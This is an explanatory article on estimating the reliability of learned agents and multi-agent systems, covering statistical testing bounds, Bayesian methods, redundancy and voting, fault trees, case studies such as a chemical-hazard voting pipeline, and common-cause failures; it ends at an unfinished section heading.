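# Assessing the reliability of multi-agent systems with learned components

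## Measuring the reliability of one learned agent

In a multi-agent system, several agents each choose actions, and the outcome depends on all of them. Two aircraft on converging courses are a small example, because each picks a manoeuvre and whether they miss each other depends on both choices. Cars merging on a motorway are a larger one. In a robot swarm, such as a few dozen drones searching a hillside for a lost walker, the machines divide the ground among themselves with no central controller. Developers also build teams of language-model agents, in which one agent writes a program, another reviews it and a third runs the tests.

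Engineers increasingly train some of an agent's behaviour from data or experience instead of writing it as rules. The reliability of the resulting learned component, such as a neural network that steers a drone, is hard to establish. An inspector can compare a hand-written program with its specification, but a neural network consists of a great many numerical weights, often with no written specification to compare them with. Assessors therefore have to estimate its reliability from its behaviour, and they usually start with one agent at a time.

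### Demands, failures and use

A demand is one complete occasion on which the system must perform, such as one encounter for a collision-avoidance system, one trip for a car, or one task for a language model. A failure is a demand on which the system does not meet a requirement set beforehand. The probability of failure on demand is the chance of failure on a demand drawn at random from the system's real use. Reliability is the probability that the system completes a stated number of demands, or runs for a stated time, without a failure under stated conditions. If the probability of failure on demand is p and the demands are independent, reliability over n demands is (1 − p)^n, so an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 in a row.

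The operational profile represents "real use" as a probability distribution over the kinds of demand the system meets. An agent's reliability can depend heavily on this profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of the yes/no reading questions in one public test set but only 55% of the multiple-choice questions in another. On those figures, a user who sends nine yes/no questions for every multiple-choice one gets a right answer about 87% of the time, and a user with the reverse mix about 59%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84% on the same two sets, the same change of mix lowers the figure only from 89% to 85%.

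Average benchmark accuracy hides this because it weights each kind of question by how many the benchmark contains, and nobody chose those numbers to match a user's work. Accuracy also describes only the benchmark's own questions. A reliability estimate covers future demands, so it also needs a statement of uncertainty.

Safety differs from reliability because it depends on how much harm failures cause. A drone that lands whenever its confidence is low may fail most of its missions without hurting anyone. A car that completes all but one in 100,000 trips is very reliable, but it may still kill someone on the trip it fails to complete. When every failure is catastrophic, the same statistics can be used to measure both reliability and safety.

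### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a tester runs n independent demands drawn from the operational profile and sees no failures. If the probability of failure per demand were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 demands without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 demands, assuming nobody changes the system after the failure.

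For systems that run continuously, the same arithmetic applies to hours or miles, and the amount of testing required soon becomes impractical. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a target that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* as a model of explicit risk-setting. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If the target for cars is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need nearly fourteen years without a fatality. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued in 1993 that testing could not establish such levels of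 reliability for software. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock examined the same question for self-driving cars in 2016.

If a Bayesian assessor starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then observes n demands without a failure, the probability that the next n demands will also pass without a failure is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or roughly one half. Claiming a longer run without failure, or claiming the same run with more confidence, requires other evidence.

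Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use evidence from before the test without assuming more than that evidence supports. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full probability distribution over p before the test begins, and few assessors could defend one. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence, based on design reviews and earlier verification, that p is at most 1 in 10,000. Many distributions are consistent with that statement, and the assessor uses the one least favourable to the claim being assessed.

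Let the claim be that p is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable distribution puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000, the worst value the prior statement allows it. It puts the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a system that violates the claim has the best chance of surviving the test. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for 1 in 10,000 and b for 1 in 1,000. After n clean demands, confidence in the claim is at least

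θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With θ at 90%, this reaches 95% after 830 clean demands. With θ at 50%, it takes 3,270, slightly more than the 2,995 of the classical test. The comparison is loose because the classical test's "95% confidence" describes the test procedure, not p. The whole reduction in demands comes from the prior evidence, so if that evidence doesn't justify setting θ at 90%, the resulting 95% isn't justified either.

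### Weighing small regions of input by how often they occur

The remaining problem is where to get a defensible prior when the component is a neural network. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method partly to address this. The method estimates the probability that a classifier, a network that attaches a label to an input such as a camera image, will misclassify a random input. It uses local robustness, the degree to which a network keeps the same answer when an input changes slightly, as evidence about the inputs around each known example.

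They demonstrate it on points in a square, each with one of two labels, which one can imagine as red and green traffic lights. They first divide the square into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same true label. This step relies on the observation that, in real image datasets, items of different classes lie some minimum distance apart. For this dataset they estimate that distance at 0.004013 and choose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 62,500 cells.

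Next they estimate how often a real input will land in each cell. They fit a smooth density to the collected data and multiply its value at the cell's centre by the cell's area.

The third step is to estimate the failure rate inside each cell, which requires knowing the right label. If all the data points in a cell have the same label, the authors use that label, and if the points disagree, they assume that the network is always wrong there. Most cells in a realistic problem contain no data, so for these they take a vote among the network's own predictions at random points in the cell. They then draw random points and measure the share that the network labels wrongly. Finally, they multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability of use and add up the products, carrying the variance of each estimate through to the total.

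The estimate for the example was 0.49%. The network's error on ordinary held-out test points was 1.8%, nearly four times as high, and on a second, sparser dataset the gap was almost tenfold (0.83% against 8.0%). Dong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks are robust. But if the test points come from the same distribution as real use, as the method assumes of its data, then the test error directly estimates the same quantity, and the cell method is far too optimistic. One likely cause is the vote in the empty cells, because a network that is wrong throughout a cell is counted as making no errors there. The published upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, matches their formula only if the column labelled "variance" holds standard deviations. If it holds variances, the bound is about 0.88%.

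Images are harder to handle because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For 256-by-256-pixel colour images from a simulated underwater vehicle, the authors trained a second network to compress each image into eight numbers, fitted the density to those numbers, and checked a random sample of cells. They then had to assume that sampling was the main source of error and that errors in the density and in the cell-by-cell failure rates were negligible, which is a major weakness in a method meant to track uncertainty.

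The approach catches problems that a single score misses. For a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the team retrained the network on deliberately perturbed images, a standard way to make it more robust. Its average precision on ordinary images fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, a large enough loss that the retraining risked lowering overall reliability. The same paper uses the estimates to support a safety argument about the whole vehicle.

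### Following a controller from its starting point

A controller makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes what it observes next, so a single input is too small a unit for measuring reliability. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) assesses controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect reward. It counts a whole run as one demand. The operational profile becomes a distribution over starting states, and a failure is a run that leads to a hazard such as a crash.

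They again divide the space, this time into small boxes of starting states, each wide enough to cover the error in the robot's sensors. For each box they compute a region that is certain to contain every state the robot could reach, step after step. This is reachability analysis. The hard part is pushing a whole box of values through a neural network, and the authors do it by representing the box as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. Most of the network's units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If a box lies entirely on one side of zero, the output is therefore exact and costs almost nothing, and only boxes that straddle zero need a new polynomial fit. When the region of reachable states touches an obstacle, the box counts as unsafe. The last step weights each box's failure probability by the chance of starting there and sums the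 results. (The paper's formula labels this sum "reliability", though it adds up failures.)

The team applied the method to a small underwater vehicle docking in a cage, using 500 starting states and data from a real tank. Their shortcut for units on one side of zero cut the mean computing time from 128.5 seconds to 6.7 seconds. It also kept the error intervals small enough to be useful, whereas with the original algorithm errors accumulated so fast that almost every starting box looked unsafe. The improved method still gave a lower reliability estimate than simulating many runs, because it counts a box as unsafe whenever a collision is possible anywhere in the computed region, including places the vehicle could never reach.

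For safety work, false alarms are better than missed dangers, but the physical trials could not show how many of the "unsafe" verdicts were false alarms. To avoid wrecking the vehicle, the researchers ran it only from starting points that the analysis had already cleared, so the trials could support only the "safe" verdicts. The computation also needs a complete model of the vehicle and its surroundings, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model.

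### Language models and uncertain prior beliefs

Nobody has a physical model of everything a user might ask a language model. HIP-LLM, a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, uses plain test results and focuses on how to combine them. A demand is one task in a session with no memory of earlier tasks. The assessor sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, divides each domain into subdomains, and counts the successes in each subdomain.

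The model has an unknown success rate in each subdomain. The assessor treats the rates within a domain as draws from one Beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1) with an unknown mean μ and an unknown strength ν. A good result on one kind of coding therefore raises the estimates for other kinds, especially those with little data of their own. Results in coding do not affect the estimate for reasoning, because the assessor treats separate domains as independent. The assessor then uses weights from the operational profile to combine the subdomain rates into a rate for each domain, and a second set of weights to combine the domain rates into one for the whole model.

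The assessor also needs prior beliefs about μ and ν. HIP-LLM accepts ranges for the numbers that describe those beliefs, runs the analysis across the ranges and reports the band of answers. A coin shows the effect. After three heads in ten tosses, a single mild prior, Beta(2, 2), gives an estimated chance of heads of 0.36. Let both of the prior's parameters vary between 1 and 3, and the estimate can fall anywhere from 0.29 to 0.43. (The authors print 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the extreme combinations.)

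The method then uses the success rate to estimate the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. Across four commercial models, the expected success rate on the next task was between 0.80 and 0.87. A model that succeeds 87% of the time completes ten tasks in a row about once in four attempts, and one that succeeds 80% of the time does so about once in nine.

The HIP-LLM paper tested its method on a simulated system with a known success rate of 0.586, using between 100 and 1,000 test results in each of four subdomains. Given the correct operational profile, HIP-LLM put the median estimate between 0.574 and 0.582, while a simple model with a flat prior gave 0.578. HIP-LLM's added complexity did not produce a closer estimate, but it did show how much the answer depended on the prior, which the simple model does not reveal.

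Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. In the version of this experiment with ten times the data, the medians under the correct profile range from 0.578 to 0.580, but the 90% interval starts at 0.583, and a median cannot lie below its own interval. On the multiple-choice reading questions, GPT-4o ranks last of the four models by raw score but second by the fitted curves. The structure of the method does not depend on these figures, but the ranking of commercial models should carry little weight.

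### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

A single failure probability does not show how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that fails 10% of the time may always fail the same tenth of its tasks, in which case users can learn not to give it those tasks. Or it may have a 10% chance of failing any task, which is the only one of the two cases where retrying helps.

Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures of such differences for language-model agents, which act through tools such as web browsers and databases. The measures fall into four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task agree in outcome, actions and cost. Robustness compares success rates before and after the experimenters inject tool faults, change data formats or reword the instructions. Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often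 the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

The consistency score for outcomes differs from reliability in the sense used so far. An agent that succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task scores (2s − 1)² for that task. Five successes in five attempts score 1, as do five failures, while three successes score 0.04. The authors intend this because they want measures that do not depend on how capable the agent is, but it means that their overall reliability score is not a probability of working without failure.

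One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Over that period, reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones, while accuracy rose much faster. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

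Most models coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Recent models gave more accurate confidence estimates, meaning that an agent claiming 80% confidence was right closer to 80% of the time. On the general tasks, though, the agents got no better at telling their own successes from their failures. Rule violations were rarer in the newest models. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

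Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, and the team ran the models in only one software framework per benchmark. They turned off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran on their providers' defaults, which may explain some of the inconsistency. The broad gap between capability and repeatability is probably real despite these limitations, but small differences between individual models may not be.

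### The assumptions underneath

All these estimates assume that the demands on an agent do not depend on how it is built. Assessors gather usage data with one agent in place and apply the resulting profile to its replacement. Collecting the profile is also difficult. Dong and colleagues assume that their dataset mirrors real use, but concede that developers often balance training data across classes on purpose.

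The statistical analysis also requires independent trials. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use fresh sessions to keep trials independent, and exclude long conversations and agents whose tasks build on one another. They also ran 300 questions in one session, then represented the effect of memory by raising the success rate on those questions from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945. This shifts the estimate, but the simulated outcomes are still independent, so the simulation cannot show how clustered failures affect the uncertainty.

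Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. After retraining, the evidence has to be collected again unless someone can argue that the old results still apply. The agent's surroundings also change, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time.

The remaining assumption is that an assessor can recognise a failure from one agent's output. This is difficult even with a single agent. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose and the agents looked much better calibrated, because some of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct. All four assumptions become doubtful when several agents work together.

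## Combining agent reliabilities into a system reliability

A team of agents can be more reliable than its members or less reliable, depending on which combinations of agent failures cause the system to fail. The structure function specifies these combinations by mapping each possible set of agent failures on a demand to whether the system fails. The system's probability of failure on demand is the total probability of the combinations that cause it to fail.

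Designers can usually specify which combinations of agent failures cause the system to fail, because they decided how the agents fit together. The probability of each combination is harder to find, because testing agents one at a time does not show how often two agents fail on the same demand. The textbook formulas assume that agents fail independently, meaning that one agent's failure does not change the probability of another's.

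### Series, k-out-of-n and majority voting

In a series system, every agent must succeed. A planner, a programmer and a tester working one after another form a series if none of them repairs the others' mistakes. Under independence their reliabilities multiply:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

If a system works only when all its agents succeed, and they fail independently, three agents that are each 95% reliable make a system that is 85.7% reliable, and ten make one that is 59.9% reliable. A ten-agent system would need agents that are each about 99.5% reliable to reach 95%.

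A k-out-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n agents succeed. If every agent has the same reliability r, the formula, which Malaiya (2020) sets out in lecture slides on fault-tolerant computing, is

R = Σ C(n, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents out of n. Suppose that five drones search a hillside, that each completes its part 90% of the time, and that a drone that fails simply drops out without disturbing the others. If the search needs all five drones, it succeeds 59% of the time. If it needs four, it succeeds 92% of the time, and if three are enough, 99%.

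The system tolerates the most agent failures when k is 1. Three agents that each fail 10% of the time all fail on only one demand in 1,000. The system still needs a way to pick the good answer out of the three, though. A test suite can often do this for a computer program, but there is usually no such test for a summary of a contract.

When nobody can check the answers, the system can return whichever answer the majority gives. With three agents this is a 2-out-of-3 system, and the formula reduces to

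R = 3r² − 2r³.

If three agents each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote fails 2.8% of the time. The vote fails about 0.03% of the time if each agent fails 1% of the time, and 65% of the time if each fails 60% of the time. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed this arrangement for computers in space and military equipment in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. They found that voting helps good components much more than mediocre ones, and that it gives no improvement when a component works less than half the time.

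Where the vote takes place in the system also matters. In Lyons and Vanderkulk's example, a computer has a 37% chance of lasting through its mission. Voting among three whole copies would lower that to 31%. Splitting the computer into 60 modules, triplicating each one and voting after each would raise it to 95%, because an error has to get past a vote before it can spread. That figure assumes perfect voting circuits. With circuits that work 99.9% of the time, reliability peaks at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules, and adding more voters beyond that lowers it. They also triplicated the voters, so that one broken voter would not necessarily stop the machine.

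The formula for majority voting among three components assumes outputs that are either 0 or 1, so two wrong components always agree and outvote the third. Agents that write free text may give three different answers, and the designer has to decide what the system does in that case. If the agents fail independently with different probabilities a, b and c, the chance that at least two fail is ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

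### Following a failure through a workflow

Most workflows mix these forms. Engineers have drawn such mixtures as fault trees since the 1960s, when Bell Labs introduced the method to analyse a ballistic missile. The system failure is at the top of the tree, and individual component failures are at the bottom. Gates between them define how failures combine. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any of its inputs fails, an AND gate only if all of them fail, and a voting gate if at least k of its N inputs fail.

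Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis* gives the example of a computer with one power supply and two processors, either of which can do the work alone. Analysts look for the minimal cut sets of such a system, the smallest groups of component failures that make it fail. The two processors together form one minimal cut set and the power supply alone forms another, so the second processor doesn't protect the computer against a power supply failure.

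In a team of language-model agents, a shared upstream agent is a single point of failure, like a shared power supply. Suppose a research agent fetches the wrong document 5% of the time, and a second agent misreads 10% of the documents it receives. If these errors are independent, the pair fails 14.5% of the time. Replacing the reader with three independent replicas and an error-free majority vote reduces this to 7.7%. Adding more replicas cannot reduce it below 5%, because when the research agent fetches the wrong document, every replica receives it, and the answer is wrong even if they all read it correctly.

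A check on the final output may not help much either. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a financial-analysis pipeline in which each agent sees only the text written by the previous agent. In the paper's experiments, 60.7% of false claims survived to the end with no checking, and 58.4% survived with a check at the end. Earlier agents had turned checkable figures into confident prose, so the information needed to verify them was gone. The paper recommends placing checks between stages, where Lyons and Vanderkulk also put their voters.

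Fault trees normally assume that components fail independently and that each gate's inputs fully determine its output. A Bayesian network can relax both assumptions. It is a diagram of events, each with a table giving its probability for every combination of the events that lead to it. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) shows how to convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each component becomes a starting node with its own failure probability, and each gate becomes a node whose table contains only zeros and ones.

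Portinale and Bobbio apply this to an industrial controller with three processing channels and a majority voter. The controller has 59 minimal cut sets, and the voter is the only component that forms one by itself. The probability of failure within 400,000 hours is 2.6% for the voter and 22.1% for the whole system. The network can also be used to infer the causes of a failure. If the system has failed, there is a 38% chance that any given processor is broken and a 12% chance that the voter is. Tables with values between zero and one can represent uncertain gates. For example, Portinale and Bobbio add a spare power supply that is available 30% of the time, so losing both main supplies no longer makes failure certain.

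*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) describes a Bayesian network for an insurance workflow in which language-model agents prepare data, fit a model of claims, review the work and explain the result. In the network, the workflow succeeds only if the modelling, review and explanation steps all succeed. The network's probabilities come from the language model's confidence in the words it produces, after calibration. In one example, confidence was about 80% for most steps and 55% for the whole workflow.

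The drop does not measure how often the workflow fails, although it resembles the effect of the series formula. With Llama 3.1, one of the three language models tested, average confidence in the workflow was 55%, yet nine of ten runs succeeded. The average stayed at about 56% when the researchers corrupted the input data in 20 different ways. Llama 2 produced the highest workflow confidence, 73%, but detected the smallest share of the planted errors, 45%. The network also leaves out the reviewing agent's main contribution to reliability, because when that agent sends work back, only the final accepted version enters the calculation.

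Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, tested a similar rule on agents that plan a search, evaluate the evidence and write an answer. Their network treats the system as failed if any of the three stages fails. On 200 questions from the StrategyQA benchmark, its predicted failure probabilities were off by almost 50 percentage points on average, because it assigned high probabilities of failure even when the answers were right. The confidence signals from the planning and evaluating agents were no better than guessing on this benchmark, and the rule cannot give them less weight. On HotpotQA, where the agents made more mistakes, the average error was 11 to 14 points. Some of that improvement is probably because a pessimistic rule is more accurate when failures are more common.

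In both networks, an early failure is fatal. A noisy-OR table is less strict, because each upstream error has only a chance of spreading to the next agent. If an agent errs 10% of the time on good input and accepts a faulty message half the time, it errs 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time when given a faulty message. Under this rule, an upstream error can only raise the risk downstream. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead has each incoming message adjust the log-odds that the receiving agent errs (the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of erring to its chance of not erring), by an amount that depends on whether the message is correct. The adjustment can be downward as well as upward, so this form can represent an agent that catches mistakes in its input.

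### A vote on chemical hazards

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) bases its network on test results instead of the agents' confidence. It takes intervals for each agent from HIP-LLM, the single-model method described above, and passes them through a structure function in which the voter can also fail. Koorosh Aslansefat is an author of this paper and of both earlier Hull papers.

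The example is a pipeline that takes a chemical substance and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. Each statement has a code, such as H225 for a highly flammable liquid and vapour. One agent finds the agency's page on the substance, a second captures the page as images, and a third reads the images and returns the codes. An answer is correct only if its set of codes matches the agency's record exactly.

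The researchers replaced the single reading agent with three, each built on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of the kind companies run on their own machines. A voter kept each code that at least two agents reported. All three agents read saved copies of the correct pages, so the results exclude failures by the two upstream agents, which voting could not have masked.

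The team first split the substances into those with one hazard statement and those with several, then used each agent's test results to calculate an interval for its failure probability on each kind. The width of these HIP-LLM intervals reflects only the range of prior beliefs, not the sampling error from having few tests.

Next comes the failure expression for the vote. Let v be the probability that the voter fails and Φ the probability that at least two agents fail. Then

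probability of system failure = v + (1 − v) × Φ.

The first term is a lower bound on the system's failure rate. If v is 5%, the system fails on at least 5% of demands however many agents vote. The second term is slightly too high because it counts cases where two agents each miss a different code, which do not make the vote fail. If one misses H225 and another misses H319, each code still gets two votes.

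The last step weights the two kinds of substance by the operational profile. If a usage log contains M demands and m of them concern one kind, the method estimates that kind's share to be between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior belief. For example, if 20 of 100 logged demands concern single-statement substances and s is 2, their share is between 19.6% and 21.6%. Tunctürk and colleagues had no log, so they assumed shares of 20% and 80%.

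The experiment used nine substances, two with a single hazard statement and seven with several. Each substance was submitted ten times to each model. Three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors. No model made a mistake on the single-statement substances. The table shows the failures on the other seven, along with two estimates of the overall probability of failure on demand. The first counts every run as a separate demand, and the second counts each substance once.

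| Configuration | Failed runs, several statements | Failure probability, counting runs | Failure probability, counting substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.0361 | 0.0038–0.3351 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 7 of 69 | 0.0822–0.1263 | 0.1187–0.4177 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 70 | 0.3390–0.3769 | 0.3265–0.5636 |
| Majority vote, calculated | – | 0.0357–0.0620 | 0.0484–0.4066 |

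At the lower end of the vote's interval, 0.0357, almost all of the estimated risk comes from the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, outvoting GPT-5-mini. On substances with several statements, their lowest estimated failure probabilities are 0.1021 and 0.4234, which multiply to 0.0432. The combinations that involve GPT-5-mini add about 0.0001, and the voter, which the team assumed to fail once in 1,000 demands, adds about 0.001, for a total of 0.0443. Giving this total an 80% weight and the tiny figure for single-statement substances a 20% weight produces 0.0357.

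The vote has a 53% to 70% chance of handling ten demands in a row without a failure, compared with 69% to 99.5% for GPT-5-mini alone.

The team did not measure how often the voter fails, so they tried several values. If it fails on 5% of demands, the vote's interval becomes 0.0830–0.1080, and the vote loses most of its advantage over Gemini alone. At 10%, the interval is 0.1312–0.1550, which is worse than Gemini. A program that counts codes is unlikely to fail that often, but the combining step must also read the agents' replies and handle missing ones.

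These figures assume that the agents fail independently. The researchers also let the agents share some or all of GPT-5-mini's failures, which raised the upper end of the vote's interval only from 0.0620 to 0.0723. But GPT-5-mini has few failures to share, and these variants leave out the case that matters most here, in which a common cause makes Gemini and Qwen fail together while GPT-5-mini succeeds.

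### How far the result can be trusted

The team checked the calculation by applying the vote to the agents' recorded answers. The voted answer was wrong in one of 90 cases, giving an interval of 0.0120–0.0499, which overlaps with the calculated interval but is somewhat lower. This only checks consistency, because both intervals come from the same runs. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but there were no such runs.

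The discrepancy arises because the failures clustered by substance. All of Gemini's mistakes were on one substance. Qwen's 30 mistakes were on three others, which it got wrong every time. If Gemini's substance were chosen at random from the seven, it would differ from Qwen's three with probability 4/7, so the lack of overlap is little evidence of anything.

The same clustering undermines the first set of intervals. A demand in this system is one substance, and the team tested nine. Running an agent ten times on the same substance shows whether it is consistent, but adds little information about how it would do on others. GPT-5-mini's 70 successful runs were ten on each of seven substances. If the 70 runs were independent demands, the standard calculation for failure-free tests would put its failure probability below 4.2% with 95% confidence. With seven demands, the bound is 35%.

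Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the analysis with each substance counted once. The last column of the table shows the results. The interval for GPT-5-mini reaches 0.3351 and the interval for the vote reaches 0.4066. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so the experiment cannot establish whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is more reliable. The substances were also a convenience sample, and their classifications are public, so some of the models' answers may have come from training data instead of the page.

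The network does not include the cause of the single wrong vote. On one of the ten runs for acetone, a server error left the system without Gemini's answer. The voter then required the two remaining agents to agree, and one of them omitted a code. This requirement had turned the arrangement into a series system, in which either agent alone could cause a failure.

The fallback could matter more than the voter failures that the team did model. Gemini lost three (3.3%) of its 90 calls. If outages continued at that rate and Qwen kept failing on 43% of the runs with several statements, the fallback would add about 1.4 percentage points to the failure probability on those substances, versus the 0.1 points assumed for the voter. Three lost calls are far too few to estimate an outage rate, but they show that a model of the vote has to cover missing answers.

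The way the researchers handled outages also affects the comparison with single agents. They excluded lost calls from Gemini's record, although a system that relied on Gemini alone would have returned nothing on those three demands. The vote still gave the right answer on two of them. Redundancy can keep a system working when one provider is down, and the intervals for the single agents don't reflect this benefit.

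### Comparing the vote with the best single agent

Tunctürk and colleagues compare the vote with the best single agent, because a designer who decides against voting has to deploy one of the models and, on these results, would choose GPT-5-mini. The three models failed on average in about 18% of the runs on substances with several statements, and comparing the vote with that average would make its calculated failure rate of 4% to 7% look like a large improvement.

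The formula for three unequal agents shows when a vote wins that comparison. Let a be the failure probability of the best agent, and assume independent failures and a perfect voter. The vote is more reliable than the best agent only if

a/(1 − a) > b/(1 − b) × c/(1 − c).

Three agents that each fail 10% of the time pass this test, since the left side is 0.111 and the right side is 0.012. If b and c are Gemini's and Qwen's failure rates on the harder substances, adding those two agents could help only if the best agent fails more than 7.8% of the time. Redundancy therefore works best among agents of similar quality, and adding a weak agent to a strong one can make the system worse.

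The comparison assumes that the designer knows which agent is best. Here GPT-5-mini's lead over Gemini is due to one substance out of seven, and the order might be different on another nine substances. The vote offers some protection against choosing a bad agent, especially Qwen. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that more agents yield "a more defensible reliability claim", though not necessarily a more reliable system. Their results give little support to the claim about defensibility, because the vote's interval is worse than GPT-5-mini's at both ends, whether one counts runs or substances. The team would have to test more substances to find out whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is more reliable, since further runs on the same nine would mostly repeat the answers they already have.

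## When agents fail together

Votes and backups work well when agents fail independently, because the agents then rarely fail on the same demand. But real agents often share something that makes them fail on the same demand, such as a base model, a data supplier or a power grid. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

On 20 December 2025, about 130,000 customers in San Francisco lost power and traffic lights went dark. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service that evening. The company later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But it said the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and so many did so at once that the requests piled up.

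Tests on one car at a time could easily miss this, because a single car at a single dark light gets its answer quickly. Multiplying the cars' individual failure rates would miss it too. If each car had a 1% chance of getting stuck in a given hour, and these failures were independent, the chance of ten particular cars getting stuck in the same hour would be 1 in 10^20.

### Why hard demands are enough

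Agents can fail together even if they share no parts, because some demands are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that such teams might produce. The difficulty of a demand x can then be measured by θ(x), the share of those programs that fail on it.

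Now draw two programs. On any one demand they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The probability that both programs fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, (E[θ])², plus the variance of the difficulty θ. That variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard.

Suppose that programs fail with probability 0.01 on 90% of demands and 0.41 on the other 10%. The average failure probability is 0.05, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of demands. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%, nearly seven times as high. If one program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, and the other program has a 34% chance of failing too. A majority vote among three programs fails 3.7% of the time, which isn't much better than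 the 5% for a single program, whereas independent failures would give 0.7%.

Adding voters helps only on demands that most programs get right. If the failure probability on the hard demands were 0.6 instead of 0.41, a very large vote would get nearly all of those demands wrong and fail about 10% of the time overall, compared with 6.9% for a single program.

The same reasoning applies to learned agents if one replaces "program" with "training run", or with one randomly sampled answer from a language model. If a model always gives the same answer to a given question, θ is always 0 or 1, so E[θ²] equals E[θ] and a second run fails whenever the first one does. Qwen came close to this in the chemical-hazard experiment.

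John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. The experiment covered only one program, written by students, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to other software, but the result refutes the idea that using separate teams is enough to make failures independent.

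Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method B also has a 10% share of hard demands, but method A finds all of them easy. Each program still fails on 5% of demands, but a program from A and a program from B fail together on only 0.09%, less often than if their failures were independent. If the two methods have the same hard demands, the figure returns to 1.69%. A designer who wants a backup for a learned agent should therefore look for one that tends to fail on different demands, perhaps a set of hand-written rules.

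### The beta factor

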